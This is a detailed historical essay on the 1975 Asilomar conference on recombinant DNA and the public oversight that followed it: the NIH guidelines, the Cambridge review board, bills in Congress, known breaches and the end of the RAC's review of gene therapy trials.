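The organisers gave law and policy two slots in the conference programme (National Academy of Sciences, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1975). Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, spoke after lunch on Monday. He praised the moratorium and told the scientists that in the end the government would decide policy.

The session on Wednesday evening was much less comfortable. Daniel Singer, a lawyer and Maxine Singer's husband, had organized the panel. Capron, who taught law at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls the couple telling him at dinner on Tuesday that the lawyers would have to shake the meeting up. After some compliments, Capron asked why the participants had spent so long on sessions that seemed remote from their task. He said that deciding how much risk is acceptable is an ethical judgement, and that a group of scientists was not competent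 to make it for everyone else. He added that academic freedom does not include a freedom to injure people.

Roger Dworkin of Indiana University discussed negligence, strict liability (responsibility for harm even without fault) and workers' compensation, and warned that an accident could lead to a multi-million-dollar lawsuit against both a scientist and a university. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required employers to keep workplaces free from hazards, and he pointed out that Congress had not written "reasonably free". He said the secretary of labor might even have final authority over the scientists' rules. Jurors, whom he described as "experts in nothing", would help decide any lawsuit. Rogers thought this was the perfect thing to say to people who valued expertise so highly.

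Several of those present remembered the lawyers' session as the turning point. Fredrickson, who used the original tapes and interviewed participants, thinks it made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The programme already listed the "discussion and adoption" of a statement for Thursday morning, so that idea did not come from the lawyers. More likely, they changed what people expected to happen if they went home without one. Capron had told the scientists that the public must have a say, and also that the law often lets expert groups regulate themselves if they do it wisely. The scientists acted at once on the second point, but the public had no part in what they did next.

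### The overnight draft and the vote

Berg, Baltimore, Brenner, Roblin and Maxine Singer spent most of that night writing the Asilomar Conference Organizing Committee's five-page *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings* (1975). Every participant had a copy when the last session opened at 8.30 on Thursday morning. Berg had to end the session by noon, when the conference's booking ended.

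He hoped to find a consensus without voting on each paragraph, but participants immediately asked how they could change the wording. Brenner forced a first vote by asking whether people agreed that the pause was over and that work should go on with appropriate safeguards. Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. The participants also accepted, with reservations, that some experiments should go ahead and others should not. The discussion became bad-tempered when they turned to which experiments needed which precautions. Several people tried to change the definitions of hazard from the floor, and somebody shouted that his working group's careful statement had been "prostituted".

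When the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked those in favour of the text as a provisional statement to raise their hands. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing the wording. Berg then asked who was against, and one observer counted about four hands, including those of Cohen, Watson and Lederberg. Waclaw Szybalski of the University of Wisconsin and Kourilsky also remember voting no, which would make five.

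Of the three best-known dissenters, Watson objected to rules for risks nobody could measure, Lederberg had said on Tuesday that he feared legislation, and Cohen gave his reason at the time. Cobb's statement to Distillations that the dissenters' reasons remain obscure therefore seems too strong, at least for these three.

The size of the majority is harder to interpret. Nobody seems to have counted the votes in favour or the people who did not vote. Anderson voted yes, although he had criticised the meeting all week and still thought fifteen years later that it had lacked people who knew about infectious disease. He told Fredrickson that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. Others may have voted yes for the same reason, since they had first seen the text that morning and lunch was waiting.

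Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the participants never discussed the fifth section of the draft, which the organisers left out of the final version because it mainly concerned American institutions. The section apparently dealt with how to check that laboratories obeyed the rules the scientists had agreed on, since the organisers put a model for such monitoring in an appendix to their report in its place.

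### The summary statement

The organisers revised the text in light of the votes and participants' later comments. The Academy approved it on 20 May 1975, and *Science* published it on 6 June. The final version, known as the summary statement of the Asilomar Conference, sets out two principles: researchers should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It also recommends that precautions be strictest at the beginning and that scientists revise them as they learn more.

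The organisers defined four levels. Each keeps the physical precautions of the levels below it.

| Level of risk | Experiments it is meant for | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | No special host or vector |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it will not be appreciably more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth; laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | Existing vectors allowed; safer ones as they become available |
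| Moderate | The result could well have a significant ability to cause disease or upset an ecosystem | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Hosts and vectors much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Disease or ecological disruption could be severe | Airlocks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and vectors whose growth scientists can confine to the laboratory |

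The organisers thought some possible experiments too dangerous for any containment then available, and asked researchers not to do them:

- copying DNA from highly dangerous disease-causing organisms, those in classes III to V of the US government's scale;
- copying DNA that contains genes for toxins;
- growing more than ten litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA could make something harmful to people, animals or plants.

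They also made the head of each laboratory responsible for telling staff about the hazards before an experiment began, training them in containment procedures, and arranging regular health checks that included blood tests. Participants agreed to give improved hosts and vectors freely to anyone who wanted them. The organisers acknowledged that hardly anybody had studied how well laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, or whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Molecular biologists did not usually do such research, so they would have to work with people who did.

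### How the rules applied to human DNA

In the summer of 1975, a researcher who wanted to cut human DNA into random fragments and copy them in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector proven unable to thrive outside it. The DNA of warm-blooded vertebrates, including humans, was more likely than that of other eukaryotes to contain hidden viruses that could cause disease in people, and the organisers were particularly worried about primates. Once the researcher had fully characterised a fragment and found it harmless, they could copy it using ordinary vectors in a moderate-risk laboratory, or in a low-risk laboratory when safer vectors became available.

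Frog DNA, which John Morrow had put into *E. coli* in 1973, counted as less dangerous because frogs are cold-blooded. Researchers could work with it in a low-risk laboratory if they used the safest host and vector available, unless the animal made a known toxin or virus. They could also work with a purified gene from any species in a low-risk laboratory, using existing vectors, if they knew what the gene did and judged it harmless.

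The 1974 letter had only asked researchers to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. Under the new rules, anyone who wanted to copy random pieces of human DNA had to wait for weakened hosts and vectors, which the organisers expected "in the near future". This work therefore faced tighter limits after the moratorium than during it. The new rules loosened the limits on some other experiments. Researchers could again extend the antibiotic resistance of disease-causing bacteria, in moderate-risk or high-risk laboratories. They could also, in principle, do the experiment with the tumour virus SV40 and *E. coli* that Berg had given up in 1971, if they used a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host.

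### Subjects the organisers ruled out

According to Cobb, Baltimore announced at the start that the conference would not discuss medical applications, commercial applications or biological weapons. Grace notes that the organisers also explicitly excluded the genetic engineering of human beings. In this respect the agenda was narrower than that of the January 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, which, according to Yi, touched on the social and ethical implications of using viruses to alter genes. Yi adds that Berg invited Roblin to that meeting because he had written about gene therapy. Roblin was now one of the organisers, so the group knew about the subject. Berg said decades later that the choice had been deliberate, partly because they were short of time and partly because such uses were speculative and not imminent, while public health and safety seemed more urgent.

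The organisers' stated reason for not discussing biological weapons was that the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 by the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries, already covered them. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, which summarises Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), gives a further motive: the organisers knew many participants were worried about weapons, but thought discussing them would lead to an alarmist overreaction.

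### The patent and the Soviet delegates

Stanford had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, and the University of California had a share in the application. Berg learned about it a few weeks before the conference and was furious, but he kept quiet, and hardly anybody else at Asilomar knew. Cobb thinks that if a journalist had found out, the meeting would have collapsed, because the scientists would have appeared to be clearing the way for their own profits.

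Cohen had a conflict of interest. He and Boyer gave talks on Monday evening, and Cohen sat on Novick's working group, which was drafting rules for a technique his university hoped to license. There is no sign that this weakened the rules. His group's draft was very cautious, and he voted against the final text. Still, the other participants did not know about the patent, so they could not take it into account. The US government granted the patent in 1980. The Emerald reports that it earned about $255 million for the two universities and the two inventors.

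The organisers' confidence in the weapons treaty was misplaced. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its secret programme as it signed. Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to help develop weapons in return for much more money for their laboratories, and Cobb writes that members of the delegation at Asilomar were involved. The Emerald mentions three such scientists, while Fredrickson lists five Soviet delegates. A National Defense University study explains that outsiders' knowledge of the programme comes from people who worked in its civilian arm, Biopreparat, and that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the most important decisions. It is therefore hard to establish how much each delegate knew in 1975. The delegates almost certainly did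 not need the conference to learn the basic technique, since Cohen and Boyer had published it in November 1973.

After the vote on Thursday, the biochemist A. A. Bayev, speaking for the Soviet delegates, told the participants that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. He agreed with the consensus and left the impression that molecular biology in his country was lagging. Fredrickson, writing in 1991, attributed the lag to the damage done to genetics under Stalin and did not mention weapons. In 1978, as director of the NIH, Fredrickson had visited Bayev's institute in Moscow to deliver a copy of the proposed revisions to the American safety guidelines.

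## 1975 to 2019: public oversight of recombinant DNA research

The RAC took until December 1975 to turn the Asilomar statement into rules that the NIH could apply to grants. A subcommittee under David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote a draft, and the full committee worked on it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July. The NIH counted half a dozen working drafts and several open meetings. At the last meeting, in La Jolla, California, the members considered three versions and ranked the possible dangers, none of which had been observed, by parliamentary procedure.

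DeWitt Stetten, the chairman, telephoned Donald Fredrickson, who had become director of the NIH only that summer, to tell him that the country had its rules. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that he later heard Stetten had returned to the room with drooping shoulders and mumbled, "He wants to have a public hearing on them."

### The guidelines of 1976

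No law required the hearing, and many scientists resented it. Fredrickson had barely heard of the enzymes that cut DNA, but he could see that critics would attack whatever he decided, and he wanted a record he could defend. His advisory committee, whose members included specialists in law and ethics, met in public in February 1976. Judge David Bazelon made the remark Fredrickson remembered longest, advising him to "let it all hang out, warts and all", because rules the public did not accept would be worthless.

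In response to the hearing, the NIH made only small changes to the text, adding some administrative structure and turning a few "shoulds" into "shalls". The published record was probably more important. In August 1976 the NIH printed the transcript together with all the letters Fredrickson had received on the subject. The series eventually ran to four volumes and 4,015 pages, and about 600 public libraries held it. Anyone who suspected a private deal between the NIH and the biologists could look up what each person had asked for.

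The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They kept four grades of physical containment, as at Asilomar, and labelled them P1 (least strict) to P4 (strictest). A separate EK scale graded how thoroughly scientists had weakened the bacterial host and its vector. Nobody could use a new vector for the restricted experiments until the RAC approved it and the NIH director certified it. Each institution needed a biohazards committee, and the scientist in charge of a project had to report accidents and other safety problems to that committee and to the NIH.

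The NIH guidelines did not have the force of law, but a scientist who broke them risked losing grants. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that the NIH had a conflict of interest because it paid for most of the research it was regulating. He was right about the conflict, but the NIH's control of grants also gave it the most effective penalty available. Other federal agencies that paid for research agreed that autumn to apply the same rules.

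Fredrickson issued the guidelines about sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting, before finishing the environmental impact statement that federal law arguably required. In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson says he had no real choice but to issue the guidelines when he did, because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists" and several towns were ready to write their own rules.

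### Cambridge holds a hearing

Harvard wanted to convert part of its Biological Laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into a P3 laboratory. In February 1976 it placed a classified advertisement in a local newspaper for a public meeting about the building work. The advertisement did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces how the plan reached the city government. Some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory would be unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the university's internal review. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary saw it and passed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

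Vellucci had been picking fights with Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to make a car park. But he also had serious reasons to take an interest in the research. His supporters lived in East Cambridge, where homes stood beside factories, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work in the city. He asked about the danger to people living near the laboratories, whereas the biologists had discussed danger to laboratory staff and to the world in general. The city had the legal power to act on his concern because it was a matter of public health.

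The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July, in front of overflowing audiences and television cameras. The NIH issued its guidelines on the day of the first hearing, and Maxine Singer brought a copy. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) draws on recordings of both hearings. Vellucci asked for a guarantee that there was no risk, which no scientist could give for any activity. Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist whose work was at stake, said that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced an organism known to be dangerous. When David Clem, a councillor, asked him what he would do if one did, Ptashne replied that the probability was extremely low, and Clem said that Ptashne had not answered the question.

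Clem had decided he could not judge the scientific risk, so he looked at how the scientists had made the rules. He thought people with a stake in an activity should not also regulate it, and he asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, compared the guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. The comparison was unfair to Singer and her colleagues, who, unlike cigarette makers, had raised the alarm about their own work. But people who did recombinant DNA experiments, or their close colleagues, had written most of the guidelines.

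Vellucci proposed a ban of at least two years on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Ptashne protested that this would stop nearly every experiment in his department, including many that nobody had called dangerous. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium instead. Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account from the time, says it applied only to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The narrower version is more likely, since it would have met Ptashne's objection. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the council later extended it by another three months.

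### The residents' review board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Some people wanted him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral members, while others wanted a panel of scientists. Sullivan rejected both ideas. He explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that partisans would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members, and that because the dispute was among scientists, he would struggle to find any who knew the subject and had not already taken a side. He chose residents from different parts of the city, including a nun who worked for a local hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease physician and two former councillors.

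Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic on the board, was close to Science for the People, so Sullivan did not keep partisans out entirely. Distillations and Cambridge Day count seven board members, but Sullivan's letter and Scheffler together name nine, including the city's health commissioner, whom Sullivan had picked as chair.

The board met twice a week for about four months and ran itself like a jury. Members visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT and staged a debate between David Baltimore and George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed the research. The Crimson reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. None of the members had done biological research, so they must have spent much of that time learning the science behind the testimony.

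They decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. Like the organisers of Asilomar, they considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside their task. But they wrote that people beyond "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should help decide which risks were worth taking.

On 7 February 1977 the council turned the recommendations into law. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that Vellucci tried once more for a complete ban, lost, and then voted with everyone else, filing an affidavit to record that he was still against it. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory in the city, whoever was paying for the work, and went beyond them in several ways:

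- Every P3 experiment had to use a specially weakened host and vector, of at least the NIH's EK2 grade.
- Laboratories had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, check as far as they could whether the bacteria survived in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's biohazards committee had to include technical staff and at least one outside resident, whom the city would approve.
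- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal, visit laboratories, and give staff a way to report violations.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.
- Nobody could do experiments that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 and EK2.

Distillations says the board essentially agreed with the NIH, but the scientists bound by the board's rules saw a larger difference. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden research the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or at Cold Spring Harbor. Harvard never used its new laboratory for recombinant DNA research. By the time it was ready, the NIH had relaxed its rules so far that the work no longer needed such a laboratory, and the space became offices.

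The best evidence that the process was fair is that Wald, who wanted the research stopped and lost, still praised the board's "sober judgement", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the other side of the argument, was also impressed. Nine or fewer residents with no stake in the experiments took four months to settle, at least for Cambridge, a dispute that scientists had been unable to settle among themselves for most of a year.

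### The bills in Congress

The Cambridge hearings made national news, and early in 1977 members of Congress began to introduce bills. Richard Ottinger of New York proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for scientists who broke the guidelines. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, wanted a commission of eleven members, most of them non-scientists, to license laboratories. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in that Congress. Cook-Deegan counts 16 over several years in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission.

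Fredrickson invited leading scientists to the NIH in February 1977 and had them read the penalty clauses. Until then most had paid little attention. Two weeks later the National Academy of Sciences held a public forum at which protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" and a union official, Anthony Mazzocchi, said working people laughed at the idea that voluntary guidelines could contain anything. Some speakers wanted to discuss the engineering of human beings, but participants kept returning to laboratory safety. Wald said people turned to safety "with relief" because it was a smaller subject that was easier to handle.

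None of the bills passed. Fredrickson and the National Library of Medicine both say Congress could not agree on what a law should do. Some members wanted one national standard that would override stricter local rules, while others wanted to let towns set stricter rules. Some thought scientists could regulate themselves. Meanwhile, scientists lobbied hard, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology. Berg told Congress that such laws would discourage young people from entering the field. In September 1977 Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill, and each later bill was weaker.

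Cook-Deegan adds other reasons. The RAC was working and had added non-scientists, evidence of safety was accumulating, and researchers had cloned the first mammalian genes, including the insulin gene, which made the benefits easier to picture. The dates support some of these reasons better than others. The main expansion of the RAC came at the end of 1978, more than a year after Kennedy gave up, so it can only have helped to defeat the later bills. The insulin news came in May 1977, at the height of the debate, and so did the most useful safety data.

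### Testing the risks and revising the rules

The RAC started rewriting the guidelines in January 1977, six months after the NIH had issued them. Fredrickson later thought that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection between the Asilomar meeting and the release of the guidelines. Ephraim Anderson had said much the same at Asilomar. Over the next two years, scientists did some of the experiments whose results had been missing from the debate.

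Laboratories now had a crippled strain of *E. coli* that bile, detergent or sunlight could kill. Stanley Falkow and a colleague at the University of Washington tested a new plasmid, pBR322, in weakened bacteria. Their results, from May 1977, showed that the combination was among the safest available. In June, participants at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the fear that *E. coli* K-12 could become an epidemic strain. Other researchers showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, which made the laboratory hybrids seem less unusual.

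Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH ran the most direct test. Their team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which catch the virus very easily. They worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a former centre of biological weapons research. The mice did not become infected. The test covered only one virus in one kind of host, but it was close to the scenario that had frightened Robert Pollack in 1971, in which gut bacteria spread a tumour virus. The test could have happened sooner, but an opponent of the research sued to block it in May 1977, and the government did not win the case until March 1978.

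The rules changed much more slowly than the evidence. The NIH had said it would revise the guidelines often, but it had not written down how, and any change now attracted lawyers. The RAC presented its new draft in September 1977. A two-day hearing followed in December, then more meetings of experts, another published draft in July 1978, a second hearing that September and 170 letters. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, thirty months after the first set. Until then the rules had hardly changed, and researchers had been obeying restrictions that many of the people who wrote them no longer believed in.

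Fredrickson accepts part of the blame, saying the NIH should have given itself the power to make small changes. He also blames the scientists, who had insisted that the NIH make the decisions because they did not want local committees second-guessing them, and then complained about how long it took. The British had started with a short set of minimum rules and let a central committee develop them case by case, whereas the Americans had tried to write everything down in advance.

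The new version exempted many experiments, lowered the containment for others, and returned more responsibility to the universities. It also set out a procedure for later changes, including abolishing the rules if they were no longer needed. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, took over appointing the RAC's members and brought in more people from outside science. Fredrickson feared that lay members would not follow the technical arguments, but he changed his mind after seeing how well the committee worked under Ray Thornton, a former congressman. He thought the long second round of consultation had added only a few weeks and a modest amount of procedure, and that afterwards no critic could claim the public had not been consulted. Public oversight was therefore most burdensome in 1977 and early 1978, when there was no agreed way to change the rules.

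### Why companies went along

The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but this gave it no leverage over companies that had no NIH grants. When Kennedy asked Fredrickson whether industry was following the guidelines, Fredrickson said its precautions were very probably just as strict. When Kennedy challenged this, Fredrickson conceded, "I don't know that." Accounts of widespread voluntary compliance, including Grace's, also depend partly on the assumption that industry's precautions were as strict as the guidelines.

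Companies did have good reasons to comply, though. There were few companies at first, and a scandal might have revived the bills in Congress. Califano had also asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research, and a company that hoped to sell a drug would eventually need the FDA's permission. One disincentive was the system's openness, since the NIH had only a limited ability to protect trade secrets in documents that companies sent to the RAC.

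Local rules were a more immediate concern because they were law. Some Californian companies moved to avoid them. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco, and Cetus put its laboratories in Emeryville instead of Berkeley. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them. Founders around Boston had less freedom to move because they wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT.

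In 1980, Biogen, which scientists from several countries had founded two years earlier, was looking for an American site. Scheffler found internal documents in which its managers weighed Cambridge's strict rules against the uncertainty elsewhere and chose Cambridge, where "the battle […] has been fought". But the city's biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could no longer function, and the council had accidentally repealed the whole ordinance in 1978. The city discovered the repeal when Biogen asked what the rules were, and Biogen then helped to write new ones. The company accepted inspections, health checks and fees, but it rejected an annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city might then close. The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations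 on DNA* reports that companies also had to share the cost of enforcing it.

The Genetics Institute, a company Ptashne helped to found, tried the opposite approach. It wanted to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had never had recombinant DNA research or rules about it. The company told the city that left-wing radicals and publicity-seeking politicians had created the old fears. About 200 unconvinced residents came to a meeting, where one alderman asked how people in Somerville were supposed to feel about something that had frightened the scientists themselves five years earlier. The company gave up on Somerville, had a similar argument in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

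Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, conclude that the strict Cambridge ordinance unexpectedly helped to anchor the industry there. The Biogen documents partly support this. Biogen's first reason for wanting Cambridge was the universities, and it chose Cambridge over towns a few miles away because the rules there were settled.

The effect of the open process on public trust is harder to judge. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, nobody came to object, which the chairman of the biohazards committee called "the biggest news". That June, a technician at the company had poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and its president had come out to sample the sewers, but Biogen still got its plant. By then, however, Cambridge badly needed jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing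 but wanted him to come anyway. Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) credits transparency and public members on safety committees with making residents feel protected, and says that recent complaints have been about noise, light and parking. The department runs the system, so it has an interest in judging it favorably. Still, residents of neighboring Somerville, who heard similar promises but had not been through the argument, turned a company away.

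### Three alleged breaches

Cook-Deegan knows of two violations of the guidelines in their first twenty years and one false alarm. All three involved scientists with federal money.

The first took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where several groups were racing Harvard to clone the gene for insulin. In January 1977 the RAC approved the plasmid pBR322, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Herbert Boyer telephoned the news from Miami to his laboratory, where somebody told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich thought approval meant he could use the plasmid, and he started work. So did a colleague, Peter Seeburg, who was cloning the gene for growth hormone. Ullrich learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February but continued until early March, when he confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene.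 William Rutter, who ran the department, talked to Stetten at the NIH, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria.

He then cloned the gene again with a plasmid that the NIH had certified, though it was less safe than the first. In May the university announced the achievement at a press conference without mentioning the earlier attempt. Nicholas Wade revealed that attempt in *Science* on 30 September. Senate hearings followed, and the university and the NIH both investigated, perhaps not thoroughly, and took no further action. New facts came out in the 1990s, when the drug company Eli Lilly fought the university over the insulin patent and Lilly's lawyers could demand documents.

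Nobody was in danger, since the plasmid turned out to be as safe as its designers had thought. It was still embarrassing that at least one senior NIH official had discussed the problem in March and the public heard nothing for six months, while Congress was deciding whether scientists could regulate themselves. Cook-Deegan thinks prompt disclosure in the spring might have led to a stricter law, or might have shown that the system could correct an honest mistake. Either is possible, but the people involved clearly preferred not to risk it.

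The false alarm came soon afterwards and involved Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had helped to draft the guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund requested his papers under the Freedom of Information Act and found that the NIH had no signed agreement covering his experiments. Thomas lost his recombinant DNA funding for five months during the investigation. Investigators concluded that the university, the NIH and Thomas had all mishandled the paperwork, but that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout.

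The third and much more serious case involved Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. He applied to the university in May 1979. Two committees could review the plan, one for research on human subjects and one for recombinant DNA, and at first each waited for the other. Cline then offered to cut up the DNA before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. This exempted him from the recombinant DNA review but made the treatment less likely to work. Four outside experts called the experiment premature.

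In July 1980, before the university had decided, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He used recombinant DNA, although he had told both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. The university's committee rejected his request the day after he finished. Neither patient seems to have benefited, though both lived for more than a decade with other treatments.

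Rumours spread among blood researchers that summer and reached W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who hoped to try gene therapy himself. He told John Fletcher, the bioethicist at the NIH's hospital, who tracked Cline down at a hotel in Montreal. Cline denied everything. In September the NIH wrote to UCLA to ask about the rumours, and in October Paul Jacobs of the *Los Angeles Times* reported the story on the front page. Cline resigned as department head and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to applications for NIH funding and for related research.

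Routine NIH checks did not find the problem in any of these cases. A reporter exposed the first, an environmental group raised the second, and a rival's suspicions and another reporter uncovered the third. This is not very surprising, since the office that ran the guidelines described itself as "desperately understaffed". Openness helped because outsiders knew the rules and could recognise a breach, and because at least some of the documents were available to anyone who asked. It did not help much with facts that nobody wrote down. Two known violations in twenty years may mean that scientists were unusually obedient or that some breaches never reached a journalist. Several people kept the UCSF case quiet for half a year, which makes it hard to rule out the second possibility.

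### Gene therapy in public

The month before Cline's experiments, leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations in the United States had written to President Carter that nobody was properly overseeing genetic engineering. The letter went to a presidential commission on medical ethics, whose executive director, Alexander Capron, was one of the lawyers who had challenged the scientists at Asilomar. The commission's report, *Splicing Life*, distinguished treatments that affect only the patient from changes that children would inherit, and suggested that a broader RAC might review them.

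By this time the RAC had much less to do, because most laboratory experiments no longer needed its attention. In 1984 it set up a working group on human gene therapy under LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University. The group wrote a list of more than a hundred questions that researchers had to answer before treating anyone, and revised it several times. It refused for the time being to consider changes that patients could pass on to their children. By December 1996 the RAC had considered 149 proposed trials.

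Cook-Deegan thinks this worked better than local review alone. University committees find it hard to refuse a star researcher who brings in money and publicity, as UCLA's committee had found with Cline. The RAC could call on the country's best experts who were not direct competitors, and its members argued in front of reporters. Walters gives similar reasons for its success. He had chaired the group, so he was partly judging his own work, but the process did catch the kinds of problems Cline had hidden from his collaborators.

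The FDA also had to approve each trial, and did so in private. In 1996 Harold Varmus, the director of the NIH, proposed to abolish the RAC because the two reviews overlapped. After objections he settled for a compromise, which the NIH (1996) published that November. The RAC would shrink from 25 members to 15 and still discuss new kinds of trial in public, but researchers would no longer need its approval.

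Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused a virus carrying a working gene into his liver. The trial was meant to test safety and could not have cured him. The RAC had debated it in public in 1995, when its approval was still required, and the researchers had agreed to put the virus into the bloodstream instead of sending it directly to the liver. The FDA later had them return to the original route, and nobody told the RAC. It is unclear whether the change made any difference to Gelsinger, but the episode is a fair example of what can go wrong when two bodies review the same trial and only one meets in public.

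Investigators found that the team had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died in related experiments. When the NIH asked other researchers using the same type of virus for their records, it learned of nearly 700 serious medical events among their patients. NIH guidelines required researchers to report such events at the time, but they had done so for fewer than one in ten. The RAC's public meetings had let outsiders examine what researchers planned to do, but the committee depended on researchers' reports to learn what then happened to patients.

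The NIH and the FDA tightened reporting and built a shared database, and the RAC continued to discuss new trials in public for almost two more decades. In 2013 an Institute of Medicine panel advised the NIH to use the RAC only for exceptional cases, because gene therapy had become a more familiar kind of medicine. In April 2019 the NIH ended the RAC's review of human trials, saying that the FDA and local committees already did this work. It replaced the RAC with a committee that advises on new biotechnologies in general and does not review individual trials. The local biosafety committees remained, although they had been the part of the system scientists liked least when they began in 1976.

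## How participants and historians have judged the 1975 model

People who cite Asilomar as a precedent often disagree about what happened there. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that the historian Luis Campos distinguished three competing accounts when he opened the fiftieth-anniversary meeting. In one account, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In another, they disrupted their own research for no good reason. In the third, a self-serving elite excluded others and used the meeting to escape regulation.

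Each account has some support. The scientists did stop, and the dangers they feared did not appear. But David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told an audience at MIT in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. Stevens and Newman, both critics of the biotechnology industry, take this as proof in *Asilomar déjà vu?* (2025) that the meeting was meant to keep the government out. In the same talk, though, Baltimore openly acknowledged the conflict, saying that "we're stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest".

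### The organisers' case

In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) defended the meeting twenty years after helping to run it. They argued that scientists had benefited from being frank about the risks. Public discussion had produced support for a measured approach, and Congress had passed no restrictive law. Officials had adopted strict rules that they could relax as knowledge grew. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments in the United States were unregulated, and good high schools taught them. Berg and Singer contrasted this with environmental regulation, where governments sometimes act only after a disaster, or keep strict rules long after they know a risk is minimal.

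They called the relaxation "timely", which is generous, since the NIH took thirty months to issue its first major revision. But the NIH did loosen the rules as the evidence came in. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, attributes the success of the 1970s approach to containment, which let researchers study a possible hazard without exposing the public to it and then use the results to revise the restrictions. He compares this to the ban on electronic devices during take-off and landing, which ended partly because manufacturers had run tests on aircraft with no passengers aboard. The NIH experiment in which mice ate bacteria carrying a tumour virus was the same kind of test. The method requires studying the hazard in isolation, which not every technology allows.

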